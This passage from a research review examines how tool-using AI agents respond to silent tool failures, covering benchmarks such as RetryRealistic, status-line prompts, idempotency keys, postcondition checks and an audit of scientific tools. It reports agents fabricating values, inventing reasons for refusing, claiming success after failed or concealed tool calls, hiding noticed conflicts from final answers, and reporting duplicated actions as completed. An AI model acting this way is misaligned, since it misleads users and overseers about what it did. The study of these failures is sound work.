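Fabrication rose for every model and every fault. With partial data it rose from 38% to 52%, which suggests that some truncated results looked incomplete to an agent that stopped to consider them. A prompt that told agents never to fabricate made no such difference with partial data.

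In Kraishan's experiment, the reasoning models noticed 9.3 points fewer faults than the ordinary models. This seems to be the opposite of what Kaynar and colleagues found, but the two experiments varied and measured different things. Kaynar and colleagues ran the same models with and without written reasoning and graded the final answer. Kraishan compared reasoning and ordinary versions from the same model family and recorded whether the agent's next words treated the tool's reply as a problem. The ordinary versions could still write a few words of reasoning before acting, so Kraishan did not compare deliberation with no deliberation.

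Kraishan's scoring also counted a fault as missed when a model had doubts but did not state them. Three of the four fault types were explicit errors, so the 9.3-point gap largely concerns failures that the tool reported. The gap was 16.6 points for the Qwen pair, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, and the two smaller gaps were not statistically significant.

Both results can hold if reasoning models question a reply in their private reasoning and are less likely to use it, but leave their doubts out of their answers. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence for this, also from pairs of Qwen3 models. With falsified search results, the larger ordinary model adopted the false answer in 75.7% of cases and its thinking version in 57.7%. For the smaller pair, the figures were 81.9% and 63.1%. The thinking versions answered only slightly more questions correctly without a search, so better knowledge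 can't explain much of the difference.

Even so, when these thinking models adopted a wrong number from the faulty code executor, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all 14 models, when a final answer adopted false content from a search or the code executor, it warned the user only 4.2% of the time, so a judge who read only the final answers would conclude that the models had noticed almost nothing.

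This explanation remains untested for Kraishan's runs. A direct test would be to run one model with and without reasoning, inject only silent faults, and score the reasoning and the final answer separately.

Reasoning can also make agents more likely to act when they shouldn't. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests they had no suitable tool to fulfil. When only an irrelevant tool was available, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model misused that tool or invented another in 36.2% of cases with thinking mode off and 56.8% with it on. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate rose only from 46.6% to 50.7%.

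Yin and colleagues then trained an older Qwen model to use tools, either with or without a required reasoning step. Before training, the model invented tool use in 34.8% of cases where it had no tools. This rose to 41.4% after training without reasoning and to 90.2% after training with reasoning. The model trained with reasoning also learned the training task better, so the two versions differed in more than the reasoning step.

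These models had no faulty result to examine and only needed to decline. In RetryRealistic, the agents could inspect their data for gaps, which may be why reasoning reduced fabrication there.

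## A success status with no usable value: what the status field and the prompt change

In RetryRealistic, an agent that couldn't use one tool could often find the answer another way. Sethi and colleagues removed the alternatives, so an agent could only admit the failure or mislead the user. Under a prompt like those companies give deployed agents, the agent never answered dishonestly when the reply's status was "error". When the status was "ok" but the reply held no usable value, it answered dishonestly in 18.8% of cases. Making the agent declare, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked removed nearly all of these dishonest answers. The experiment included no working tools, though, so it is unknown whether this requirement makes the agent perform worse when tools work.

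### One unreadable balance, four answers

The benchmark has 1,024 questions about 16 fictional internal systems, such as a bank, a warehouse and a medical laboratory. Each question asks for an exact value that only a tool can supply. The agent had to call the tool on its first turn, could call it again on the next two, and then had to answer. Every call returned the same faulty reply, so retrying didn't help.

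In the account-balance example from the first section, the tool returns `{"status": "ok", "data": {"value": #Zx!!}}`. Sethi and colleagues sort the possible answers into four kinds:

| Label | Example | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | "The account service returned an unreadable value, so I cannot give you the balance." | Withheld the value and gave the real reason |
| Unfaithful refusal | "I am not able to access account balances." | Withheld the value and made up a reason |
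| Hedged | "The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted." | Passed on a value with a warning |
| Fabrication | "The current balance is $4,182.30." | Gave a value without a warning |

Unfaithful refusals and fabrications both count as dishonest. Under the deployment prompt, 96 of the 97 dishonest answers were fabrications. Only one of the 5,111 responses across the study was hedged.

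The published fabrication rates count both an agent that answers "The current balance is #Zx!!" and one that invents a balance of $4,182.30. The garbled answer does less harm because a person would see at once that something was wrong, although a program might store it without detecting the error.

These figures cover 688 of the questions. The other 336 asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so an agent that said it had no access to the information was telling the truth. The model that judged the answers often marked such refusals as unfaithful. A human annotator checked ten of these labels and agreed with none, so Sethi and colleagues excluded those 336 questions.

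### Status and content

The deployment prompt told the agent to base its answer on the value the tool returned. A neutral prompt left that instruction out. The table gives the share of dishonest answers under each prompt, with 86 questions per fault.

| Fault | Status | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Reply cut off before the value | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |
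| Empty result | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Needed field missing | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired data | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Redacted value | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |

The two worst faults put a placeholder where the answer should be. An agent looking for the balance finds a field called "value" and can complete the task by copying its contents. If the reply breaks off before that field, the agent has nothing to copy and would have to invent a number. Telling the agent to rely on the tool's value raised the rate by 15 points for redacted values but not for truncated replies, which fits this explanation.

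Truncation was the worst fault in RetryRealistic only because the remaining rows there still looked like enough for an answer.

Sethi and colleagues conclude that dishonesty depends almost entirely on whether the reply signals the failure. The zeros in the table support this, but the status can't explain why the dishonesty rate under "ok" ranges from 3.5% to 45.3%. The error replies also described a failure and contained no value to copy, so the status wasn't the only difference. Isolating its effect would require sending the same placeholder with both "ok" and "error".

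The closest comparison to an error in the data is an empty result, which also gives the agent nothing to copy. Agents answered dishonestly in 8.1% of cases with an empty result and in none with an error. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents also fabricated slightly less often after a denial than after an empty result. A clear error therefore seems to help somewhat by itself, and more when it replaces something the agent could mistake for an answer.

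Even when a tool reports a failure, a model may answer dishonestly if the user pressures it. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu and colleagues showed six models a user's request and a failed tool result, and 22.8% of the responses still claimed success. In the three models they tested first, the rate was 85.0% when the request forced a choice, and it was also high when the user wanted the failure concealed. It was close to zero when the request was neutral or merely urgent. Each kind of pressure came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. In Sethi and colleagues' study, users asked plain questions, which may be one reason the error replies produced no dishonest answers.

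### The required status line

As a remedy, Sethi and colleagues add a short instruction to the end of the prompt. Before answering, the agent must write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, choosing FAILED whenever the tool has not returned a usable value. The instruction's examples of failure include errors, empty results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape.

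On the 688 questions, this reduced dishonest answers from 97 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). Ninety-two answers became honest and one became dishonest. Two weaker versions only told the agent to verify that the reply contained the requested information. Dishonest answers made up 4.51% of the total when this check replaced the instruction to rely on the tool's value, and 6.54% when it was added to that instruction.

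Sethi and colleagues think the status line works because it gives the agent an explicit alternative to answering. The deployment prompt asked for an answer and described no alternative. The position of the line probably helps too. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so a model that has just written FAILED is less likely to continue with a balance.

The list of examples may account for part of the remedy's effect, though, because it names every fault in the benchmark except stale and truncated data. Sethi and colleagues chose the remedy on half of the 16 systems and confirmed it on the other half, but the same eight faults occurred in both. Their results therefore show that the remedy carries over to new subject matter, though it might work less well against a fault that the list doesn't mention.

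The remedy had a smaller effect in prompts taken from three open-source frameworks for building agents:

| Framework | Dishonest without the status line | With the status line |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 28.29% | 6.09% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 3.56% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 5.81% |

Of the prompts tested, CrewAI's insisted most on a final answer and also produced the most dishonesty, though its row covers only the eight systems held back for confirmation. The status line cut dishonest answers by about 94% with Sethi and colleagues' own prompt, but by only about half with smolagents'. They also read the prompts of nine frameworks, including these three, and found that none specified what an agent should do when a tool fails.

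A program can also read the status line. When the agent declared FAILED, the judge rated the rest of the answer honest more than 99.6% of the time. The agent fabricated in almost half of the cases where it left the line out, so a program should treat a missing line as a warning.

Most of this evidence comes from one fairly small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three other models also fabricated 6 to 17 points more under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one, and they fabricated less when instructed to verify. Sethi and colleagues apparently didn't test the status line on those models. The tools were stubs that returned prepared replies, so the results don't show how often real tools fail in these ways. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is from the same family as the main model and may favour answers like its own. It agreed well with the one human annotator, but the comparison covered only 30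 answers.

### What if the tool worked?

Every reply in the benchmark was unusable, so FAILED was always the right declaration. An agent that wrote FAILED after every call would have got a perfect score, so the experiment can't show whether the status line makes agents reject good data.

This matters because most calls succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of calls return an unusable value, with the same mix of faults as in the benchmark. The status line would prevent a dishonest answer in

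0.02 × 13.23% ≈ 0.26%

of all calls. If it also made the agent reject more than about 0.27% of good replies, it would block more good answers than it prevented dishonest ones. A false balance is usually worse than a needless refusal, so the remedy could still be worthwhile above that rate. But a false-rejection rate too small to notice in a test of a few hundred questions could cancel much of the benefit.

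Sun and colleagues found that warnings can also make models reject correct outputs. In their accept-or-reject test, the smaller models mostly made mistakes by trusting wrong outputs when the prompt gave no warning. When the prompt mentioned that the tool could be wrong, they rejected far more outputs, including many correct ones. The larger models made both kinds of mistake at similar rates.

### Four instructions compared

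| Study | What the prompt added | Result measured | Without | With | Effect when the tool worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The tool can be wrong, so verify its output | Sums that GPT-3.5 got right despite a wrong calculator | 46% | 81% | Smaller models rejected many correct outputs |
| Kraishan | After each call, check whether the result is as expected | Corrupted values noticed | 60.6% | 59.6% | No measurable change in false alarms |
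| Kaynar and colleagues | Report unavailable data and never invent a value | Fabricated answers, all faults | 17.3% | 13.7% | Not reported |
| | | Fabricated answers, partial data | 38% | 40% | Not reported |
| Sethi and colleagues | Declare OK or FAILED before answering | Dishonest answers | 14.10% | 0.87% | Not tested |

An instruction seems to help when the fault is visible in the tool's reply and the agent has an acceptable way to respond to it. The clearest evidence that visibility matters comes from Kaynar and colleagues, who gave the same instruction for every fault. The instruction cut fabrication from 15% to 6% when the tool denied permission and from 13% to 7% when a login was missing. It didn't reduce fabrication with partial data, since an agent that treats half a table as the whole table doesn't recognize its answer as fabricated.

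The models that Sun and colleagues tested could also detect the fault, because they could often work out the sum themselves, and they could respond by giving their own answer. The disclaimer helped most where scores were lowest without it. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's score by 35 points, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%.

Kraishan's result is harder to explain. Kraishan added a line asking for a brief check but didn't specify what the agent should do if the check failed. That could be why the line had no effect, but so could the distraction of a longer task or corrupted values with no sign of a fault. Kraishan also tried only one wording, on one pair of models.

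*Failure-Transparent Agents* gives more direct evidence that giving an agent a place to report the failure helps. Every failure in that test was already visible. An instruction to disclose limitations and make no unsupported claims cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. A form with four required fields, for status, evidence, limitation and next action, cut them to 0.8%. The share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%, because an agent can explain the problem and suggest a next step without the missing data. The form changed the wording, rules and layout at once, so it's unclear which mattered. The test also included no working tools, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't rule out needless refusals.

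These studies used different models, tasks and measures, so the pattern is only a hypothesis that fits all of them. Adding the status line to RetryRealistic would be a good test. If the hypothesis is right, an agent that receives half of the revenue rows will write OK and report 32,000 dollars.

### Making the tool declare its failures

Sethi and colleagues suggest another remedy, which they didn't test. The tool, or a program between the tool and the agent, could report unusable results as errors. The account service would then return "error: unreadable value" instead of #Zx!!, and the agent would no longer have to infer the failure.

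The Model Context Protocol (2025), a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools, already provides a way to do this. It distinguishes protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, from tool execution errors, such as a failure of the service behind the tool. A tool reports an execution error by setting the field `isError` to true in its result. According to *Errors*, a page in the protocol's programmer documentation, the model receives tool errors and can recover from them, but never receives protocol errors.

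An error in the wrong category can therefore fail to reach the agent. In an example from a proposal to change the Model Context Protocol, a model tries to book a flight for a past date. Under the old rules, a tool could report the bad date as a protocol error. Since November 2025, the standard has classed invalid inputs as tool execution errors so that the model can correct itself (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2025).

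The `isError` field only helps if the tool's code detects the failure. The standard also lets a tool publish an output schema, which describes the fields and types its replies should have, and a program can check each reply against it. A schema that requires a number for the balance would catch #Zx!!, a redacted placeholder, a null and a missing field. A text field such as a flight's status would also need a list of permitted values, because "[REDACTED]" is a valid string. Last week's balance would still pass, as would half of the revenue rows unless the schema specified how many to expect.

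Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested a more ambitious check on ToolMaze, the benchmark of tool chains with injected faults. Their program learned rules from fault-free runs of other tasks, for instance that a price is always positive or that a reply repeats the product number in the request. When a reply broke a rule, the program left the reply unchanged but attached a notice naming the problem and listing other tools to use. The agent was free to ignore the notice.

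Adding the notice raised completed tasks across four models from 35 to 90 out of 320 (10.9% to 28.1%). The prompt in both conditions already told agents to inspect unexpected results, so the notice helped beyond that general instruction. A simpler version that checked replies only against schemas raised one model's completions from 13 to 21 out of 80, compared with 25 for the learned rules. The simpler version also issued about 50% more notices.

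Most of this improvement came from the list of alternative tools. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list and kept the warning, agents completed no more tasks than they had without any notice. Restoring the list added 11.4 points. This is compatible with Sethi and colleagues' results because their benchmark counts an agent that learns of a failure and honestly gives up as a success, while Panthi and Abdelfattah counted completed tasks. Telling an agent that a tool failed can be enough to get an honest report, but the agent also needs another way to get the data if it is to complete the task.

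Unlike the prompt tests by Sethi and Zhu, this test included fault-free runs. In those runs, agents completed 74 of 114 tasks both with and without the monitor, which issued 16 false notices. Five tasks succeeded only with the monitor, and five only without it. The possible effect ranges from about five points worse to five points better, so the monitor could still cause a small drop in completions.

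Detection is the main limit. The program caught about 80% of ToolMaze's silent faults, but only about 46% of those in a second set, which was based on failures in a real system and written by someone who hadn't seen the program's rules. In one model's runs on the second set, the program caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 that left text corrupted but plausible. A tool can't report a failure that its checks miss, and in those cases the agent still receives a success status and a believable value.

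## Actions whose reply does not match their effect: timeouts, partial writes and safe retries

An agent can safely repeat a read, but repeating a write can charge a customer twice. Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper, a small program between the agent and its tools, that checks the state of the world before retrying a write. At their highest fault level, the wrapper raised task success from 64% to 100% on one task and cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20%. But the published version checks only after an unclear reply, so it would miss a write that the tool acknowledged but never applied.

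### Four mismatches in one task

In that task, the agent creates a customer record, sets the customer's status to active and sends exactly one welcome message. The table applies Mansoor and colleagues' four mismatches to this example.

| Mismatch | What happened | What the agent sees | Naive response | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the server has acted | The message went out, but the confirmation got lost | A timeout | Send the message again | A second welcome message |
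| Update not yet visible | The record exists, but the lookup reached a copy of the database that doesn't have it yet | No such customer | Create the record again | Two records for one customer |
| Compound action applied in part | The status changed, but the activation date stayed empty | Possibly a success code | Carry on | An active customer with an incomplete record |
| Conflict with another writer | A colleague changed the record after the agent read it | A rejected update | Force the same update through | The colleague's change disappears |

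Only the partial write with a success code is a silent failure in the sense used here. After a timeout, the agent knows something went wrong but not whether the message went out. Giving up isn't safe either, because the customer may get no message. A conflict means the agent's information is out of date. The agent should read the record again and, if a colleague has just closed the account for fraud, drop the activation.

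### A check with three answers

The wrapper's postcondition check can return true, false or unknown. Suppose the check looks up a new customer one second after the agent creates the record, and finds nothing. If the database can take a minute to update all its copies, the check should return unknown, and the wrapper should wait and repeat it. Repeating the check is safe because it only reads data. A check that could return only true or false would have to return false, and the wrapper would then create a second record.

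Confirming that the record exists is not enough, because the half-activated customer in the table has a record too. Mansoor and colleagues therefore test the fields that the action should have changed:

C(S′) = [status = active] ∧ [activated_at ≠ null]

A program can't work out this condition from the call alone, so an engineer has to write one for each task. This one is incomplete because it doesn't count welcome messages, so it would still pass if a customer received two.

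### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label that the caller attaches to a request. The server stores the key with the outcome, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored outcome without repeating the action. If an agent's request to send a welcome message times out, the agent can resend it with the same key, and the customer will get only one message even if the first request went through.

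Mansoor and colleagues compute the key as

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket),

where the payload is the content of the request and the last term is the time, rounded to some interval. The hash function always turns the same inputs into the same string, so a retry normally gets the same key. The rounded time is a weak point, though. A retry that falls into the next interval gets a new key, and the server treats it as a new request. Conversely, if a user really wants two identical payments within one interval, they share a key and the server makes only one. It is safer to give each intended action its own identifier and derive the key from that.

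In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how much idempotency keys help by giving nine recent models tasks in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing and email. A program checked each run against a record of what the services had done. At first, few of the services accepted keys. When Li made keys available on every write that was unsafe to repeat, four of the models attached them in 98% of runs with a fault, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%.

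The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that a small change in wording can cause such mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled a second key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". The Sol and Terra versions reused the valid key every time. The program running the agent can avoid the problem by storing the keys and attaching them to requests itself.

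An idempotency key prevents a retry from repeating an action, but it doesn't show whether the first attempt took effect. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed recorded model responses through a system and crashed it at chosen points. With keys, a log of actions and a check of the target after each crash, the system repeated no actions in 200 trials, whereas each of three simpler versions repeated 117. With the check switched off, the system still repeated no actions, but in all 100 trials where the crash came after the effect, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one.

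### What the wrapper achieved

Mansoor and colleagues tested one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on the customer task and the invoice task described in the first section. They used three fault levels, with and without the wrapper, and ran each combination 25 times. The probability of a call timing out rose from 5% at the low level to 35% at the high level, and the other three mismatches also became more common.

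| Task and fault level | Success, no wrapper | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, no wrapper | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Each cell has only 25 runs, so a single run changes a rate by four percentage points. The improvements at the high level on the customer task are very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0016 for success and 0.0005 for duplicates). The drops in duplicates at the low and medium levels on that task narrowly miss statistical significance, although the paper's results summary describes the reduction as significant in every setting.

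The task requires exactly one message, so a 100% success rate with 20% duplicates looks contradictory. The printed postcondition doesn't count messages, which would explain the discrepancy.

In a separate run on the customer task at the medium level, Mansoor and colleagues tested which part of the wrapper mattered. Success was about 58% with blind retries, 80% with checking but no retries, and 72% with both. Duplicate rates were about 42%, 20% and 28%. Checking alone did at least as well as the full wrapper, probably because many of the timed-out actions had already taken effect, so a retry mainly added to the risk of a duplicate. The difference is small and may be due to chance. The success and duplicate rates add up to 100% in each version, which suggests that duplicates were counted as failures in this run, unlike in the main experiment.

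The comparison also overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the prompt for the unwrapped agent told it to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out keys. Li didn't give agents those instructions. Their tasks ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, and after a lost confirmation the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. Li also rebuilt the verify-before-retry wrapper and tried it on four models. It made almost no difference to the three stronger ones and raised the weakest from 59% to 62% on a measure that requires completing the task without duplicating any action. Removing the closing sentence had a larger effect, raising duplicates from 12% to 22% on faults that an immediate check could have resolved.

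### When the first request is still on its way

An agent can check correctly before retrying and still cause a duplicate. Suppose its request to send a welcome message times out. The agent looks in the sent folder, finds nothing and sends the message again. Then the first request, which was waiting in a queue, goes through as well.

Li proves that checking alone can't rule out a duplicate action after a timeout. Li compares two cases that look the same when the timeout occurs, one in which the request never executes and one in which it executes after a delay δ. Until that effect becomes visible, every read gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes the task in the first case has to resend the request within some time T. If δ is longer than T plus the lag λ before reads show new effects, the agent will also resend it in the second case, and the action will happen twice.

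In Li's tests, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs where the first request executed 90 seconds late. Waiting 120 seconds before checking eliminated almost all the duplicates, but only because the delay was fixed. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited an hour before checking got 84% of runs right and took 50 minutes on average. With keys available, agents got 92% right in about a minute.

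A network can also deliver one request twice. The tool reports success, so the agent has no reason to check, and 74% of runs with the same six models ended with a duplicate. Only a key on the first request prevents this. Some client software has a similar effect because it retries timed-out requests before the agent sees any error. In Li's tests, these hidden retries lowered the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%.

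Users seldom learn of these duplicates. In 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent reported the task as completed.

### The success that nobody checks

The printed algorithm sends the request and reads the reply. It returns success at once if the reply is a success, and failure if the reply is a definite failure. It waits and runs the check only if the reply is ambiguous, then sends the request again if the result is false.

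If the activation tool replies "success" but the customer's status never changes, the algorithm accepts the reply and never runs the check that would have found the problem. It would also miss a partial write with a success code. The gap is surprising because Mansoor and colleagues list this case themselves and make it a design principle to verify effects without relying on the reply.

The printed version has a second defect. With one retry allowed, as in the experiment, the loop ends after the retry, so the algorithm returns failure without reading the second reply. The code used in the experiment may differ.

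To catch a false success, the check has to run whenever the reply is anything other than a definite failure:

1. Send the request with its key.
2. If the reply is a definite failure, return failure.
3. Otherwise run the check, even if the reply was a success.
4. If the result is true, return success.
5. If it is unknown, wait and check again, up to a limit.
6. If it is false, retry only where a repeat is harmless. Otherwise return "unresolved".

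Retrying safely is harder after a false success than after a timeout. If the server has stored "success" under the key, a retry with the same key may return the stored reply and again do nothing. A new key avoids this, but if the first update is only late, the action could happen twice. The wrapper can safely set a customer's status to active twice, but it should ask a person before repeating a welcome message or a payment. Li's proof that keys are sufficient doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that an acknowledged request has taken effect.

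Neither Li nor Xu injected a success reply to a write that never happened, but such failures do occur. *Resilient Write* (2026) describes an agent that tried to save a report containing a redacted access key. A safety filter in the file tool rejected the text without returning a structured error, and the agent kept sending the same content. Reading the file back would have shown that the write had failed but not why, and retrying with the same text would have been useless.

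Rodrigues and colleagues provide some evidence that checking after an apparent success reduces silent failures. When models had to measure a mechanical part before claiming it was finished, 5 of 156 attempts failed silently, compared with 22 of 156 when they wrote the code in a single pass. Models in the measured condition also got feedback while they worked, so the check may not explain the whole improvement.

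The check also has to read the actual state of the system the tool was meant to change, as the end-to-end argument requires. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a precondition and a postcondition, but the postcondition examines only the returned result and the program's own record of what it knows, so a well-formed "customer activated" reply could pass even if nothing had changed. The paper's main tests measured ordinary task success. With GPT-5.2, for instance, ToolGate completed 45% of a set of repository-management tasks, and the best alternative completed 39%. These results don't show how ToolGate handles false replies.

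### What the extra check costs

The most obvious cost is one more read for every write. Customer activation would need at least six calls instead of three.

Stale reads are a bigger problem because they make successful writes look like failures. Suppose 3% of acknowledged writes are missing, roughly as in the earlier worked example, and a quarter of first reads are stale. Out of 100 acknowledged writes, the check would flag the 3 missing writes and about 24 successful ones, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. Waiting before checking reduces these false alarms if someone knows how long to wait. According to *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026), a browser click can return its normal reply when the web application has only scheduled the write for later.

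Being able to check a write can make an agent less careful. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of the non-repeatable writes that they could read back, but only 13% of those that they couldn't. They trusted reads that might be out of date, whereas when they had no way to check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew what had happened. When one model was told that a safety program would verify before any retry, it almost stopped asking the operator, and its duplicates after late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

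An agent can't verify some effects by reading them back. For example, a sent folder may show that the welcome message was sent, but not that it reached the customer.

A check on an action's effect can also pass when the action has failed. In a case from *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, an agent had to turn off a user's automatic email reply. The call returned no error, and the agent quoted the new field value as proof. But the agent had stored text where the system expected a true-or-false value, and any non-empty text counts as true, so the automatic reply stayed on. A check that looked only for the text the agent had written would have passed.

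A check can also be accurate when it runs but out of date soon after. In a stress test from *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents repaired a database while an outside process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that the fault was fixed after making a test write that succeeded just before the fault came back.

### Holding back what cannot be undone

Another approach is to delay irreversible actions until the rest of the task is ready. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups tool calls into transactions. It carries out reversible actions, such as a hotel booking, immediately and cancels them if a later step fails. It holds emails and money transfers until the whole group is ready. A welcome message would therefore wait until the customer record and status were in place.

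In a test on 30 retail customer-service tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault on each call, Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or unfinished changes behind. Most alternatives completed between 0% and 7%, but a simpler method that restores a checkpoint and replays the work reached 53%, one task fewer than Atomix. In 500 trials where a workflow failed and its email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none and the checkpoint method sent 200. Atomix's protection depends on correct labels, however. When the researchers deliberately put the email in the wrong category, 300 went out.

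For files and other local state, *Cordon* (2026) has the agent work on a shadow copy, and the agent's changes reach the real files only if the program approves them. Cordon can't undo effects outside that copy, so it either blocks actions that would have such effects or records that they reached outside the copy.

Transactions still need postcondition checks. Mohammadi and colleagues injected faults such as lost replies and duplicate deliveries, but not a success reply to a write that never happened. If the tool acknowledged the status update but never applied it, Atomix would presumably still release the welcome message. Developers can add a test that runs before a transaction commits, and that test could read the customer's status.

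Atomix also introduces a gap between reply and effect. While Atomix holds an email, the agent receives a reply that the email is queued. This is accurate, but Atomix discards the email if a later step fails. The agent should therefore wait for the transaction's final outcome before telling the user that the email was sent.

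## Where the signal is lost in practice: an audit of scientific tools and a system in daily use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the faults, but two studies from 2026 looked for faults that occurred on their own. Singh and colleagues tested scientific databases through an agent and confirmed 91 failures, most of them in the software between the agent and the database. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant in daily use. At least 28 times, an error signal existed in that system but never reached a person in a usable form.

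### The ToolUniverse audit

ToolUniverse is an open collection of scientific tools for agents. A wrapper translates an agent's database request for the database's API, the interface that other programs use. The answer comes back the same way. Singh and colleagues wanted to know where information disappears along this chain. They counted silent failures by their own definition, given in the first section.

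The audit covered a random sample of 63 databases and similar resources. A coding agent read the documentation, release notes and bug reports for each one and listed suspected failures, mostly inconsistencies between the website, the API and the wrapper. Another agent then used the tools to answer concrete questions that didn't mention the suspected fault, and the coding agent judged the results. Two of the researchers rechecked 198 test cases from 15 of the resources by hand and confirmed 91 failures (46%).

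| Where the failure arose | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API | 52 | The API for BiGG Models, a collection of metabolic models, gives no organism for a model whose organism the website shows |
| Wrapper | 25 | The wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, drops the field showing which submissions count towards a variant's classification |
| Database, agent or undetermined | 14 | The agent read a logarithmic score of 500 as a raw count |

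The 46% is the share of suspected failures that the researchers could confirm, so it doesn't show how often ordinary calls fail. The paper is also inconsistent about how the 15 resources were chosen. It describes them in one place as chosen for their documented candidate failures and in another as chosen at random.

The split between API and wrapper is also uncertain, because some labels don't fit their descriptions. For example, one case is counted as a misinterpretation by the agent, although the wrapper had left out the field in question. The total also includes features that a website has but its API lacks. These cases are not silent failures in the sense used here, because an agent can't call a missing feature and so gets no misleading reply. Most of the confirmed faults arose before the answer reached the agent, but the audit mainly searched for faults of that kind.

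### One genome record

The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, can make a correct record misleading by dropping information about quality. The API's record for a bacterial genome includes estimates of how complete the genome is and how much foreign DNA contaminates it, along with an overall quality rating. The wrapper leaves out all three and returns a valid record with no sign that anything is missing. If a biologist asks an agent to choose a genome for a comparison, the agent could choose a badly contaminated one.

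The wrapper also drops the label that marks some genomes as references, so the agent may treat an ordinary genome as the standard one. It returns BV-BRC's own identifier but omits the accession numbers that would help the agent find the genome in other databases and check its quality there.

Checking the reply against the wrapper's schema, one of the remedies discussed earlier, would not help because the schema omits the same fields. The missing fields would be easy to add to the wrapper's output, but a person or program would first have to find the omission by comparing that output with the API's reply.

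Other tools in the audit returned too little information in more familiar ways. For trials without posted results, the ClinicalTrials.gov wrapper returned a success status and an empty list of outcomes, whereas the website shows "No Results Posted". A search of EMDB, a database of molecular structures, could return at most 1,000 of more than 61,000 entries. Singh and colleagues observed that the agent generally reported explicit failures but often didn't mention that results might be truncated, although they didn't measure the frequency.

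Bug reports show similar faults elsewhere. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) classifies 833 discussions of faults in programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. One category includes programs that return success after the underlying tool has failed. In the program basic-memory, a search path containing `part-of` returned results, but one containing `part_of` returned nothing even though matching notes existed. The researchers chose projects with many fault reports to find a wide range of faults, so their counts don't show how common each fault is.

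### Twenty-two incidents in one assistant

Wu built and uses the assistant, which runs on one Mac and communicates over WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs collect material, process it with language models and send the results to the user. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 governance checks, which look for violations of system-wide rules. Wu included an incident only if it reached the live system, continued for a time while every automated indicator looked normal, and ended with a full written investigation.

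| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating environment behaves unexpectedly | 1 | A macOS command stopped at a malformed character and disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
| The code relies on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| A layer discards an error or its cause | 5 | A daily digest failed twice with an error that didn't identify the cause |
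| The system turns an error into plausible content | 4 | A language model invented a crisis at a technology company |
| Someone omits a step, or a diagnostic tool can't see the fault | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Wu reports that failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. This range is approximate, since the paper also describes a nine-hour outage and a fault in the checks that lasted months. The longest failures involved permissions, schedules and the monitoring itself, where the code was often simple.

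A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures, for instance by noticing that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would.

These percentages come from a single system with an unusually attentive user. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, the Anthropic model that had helped build the system and drafted the paper. Nobody independent checked the classification. The study also can't include failures that nobody has noticed yet. The investigations and the code are public, though, so other engineers can check how each failure happened.

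### An error message becomes a news analysis

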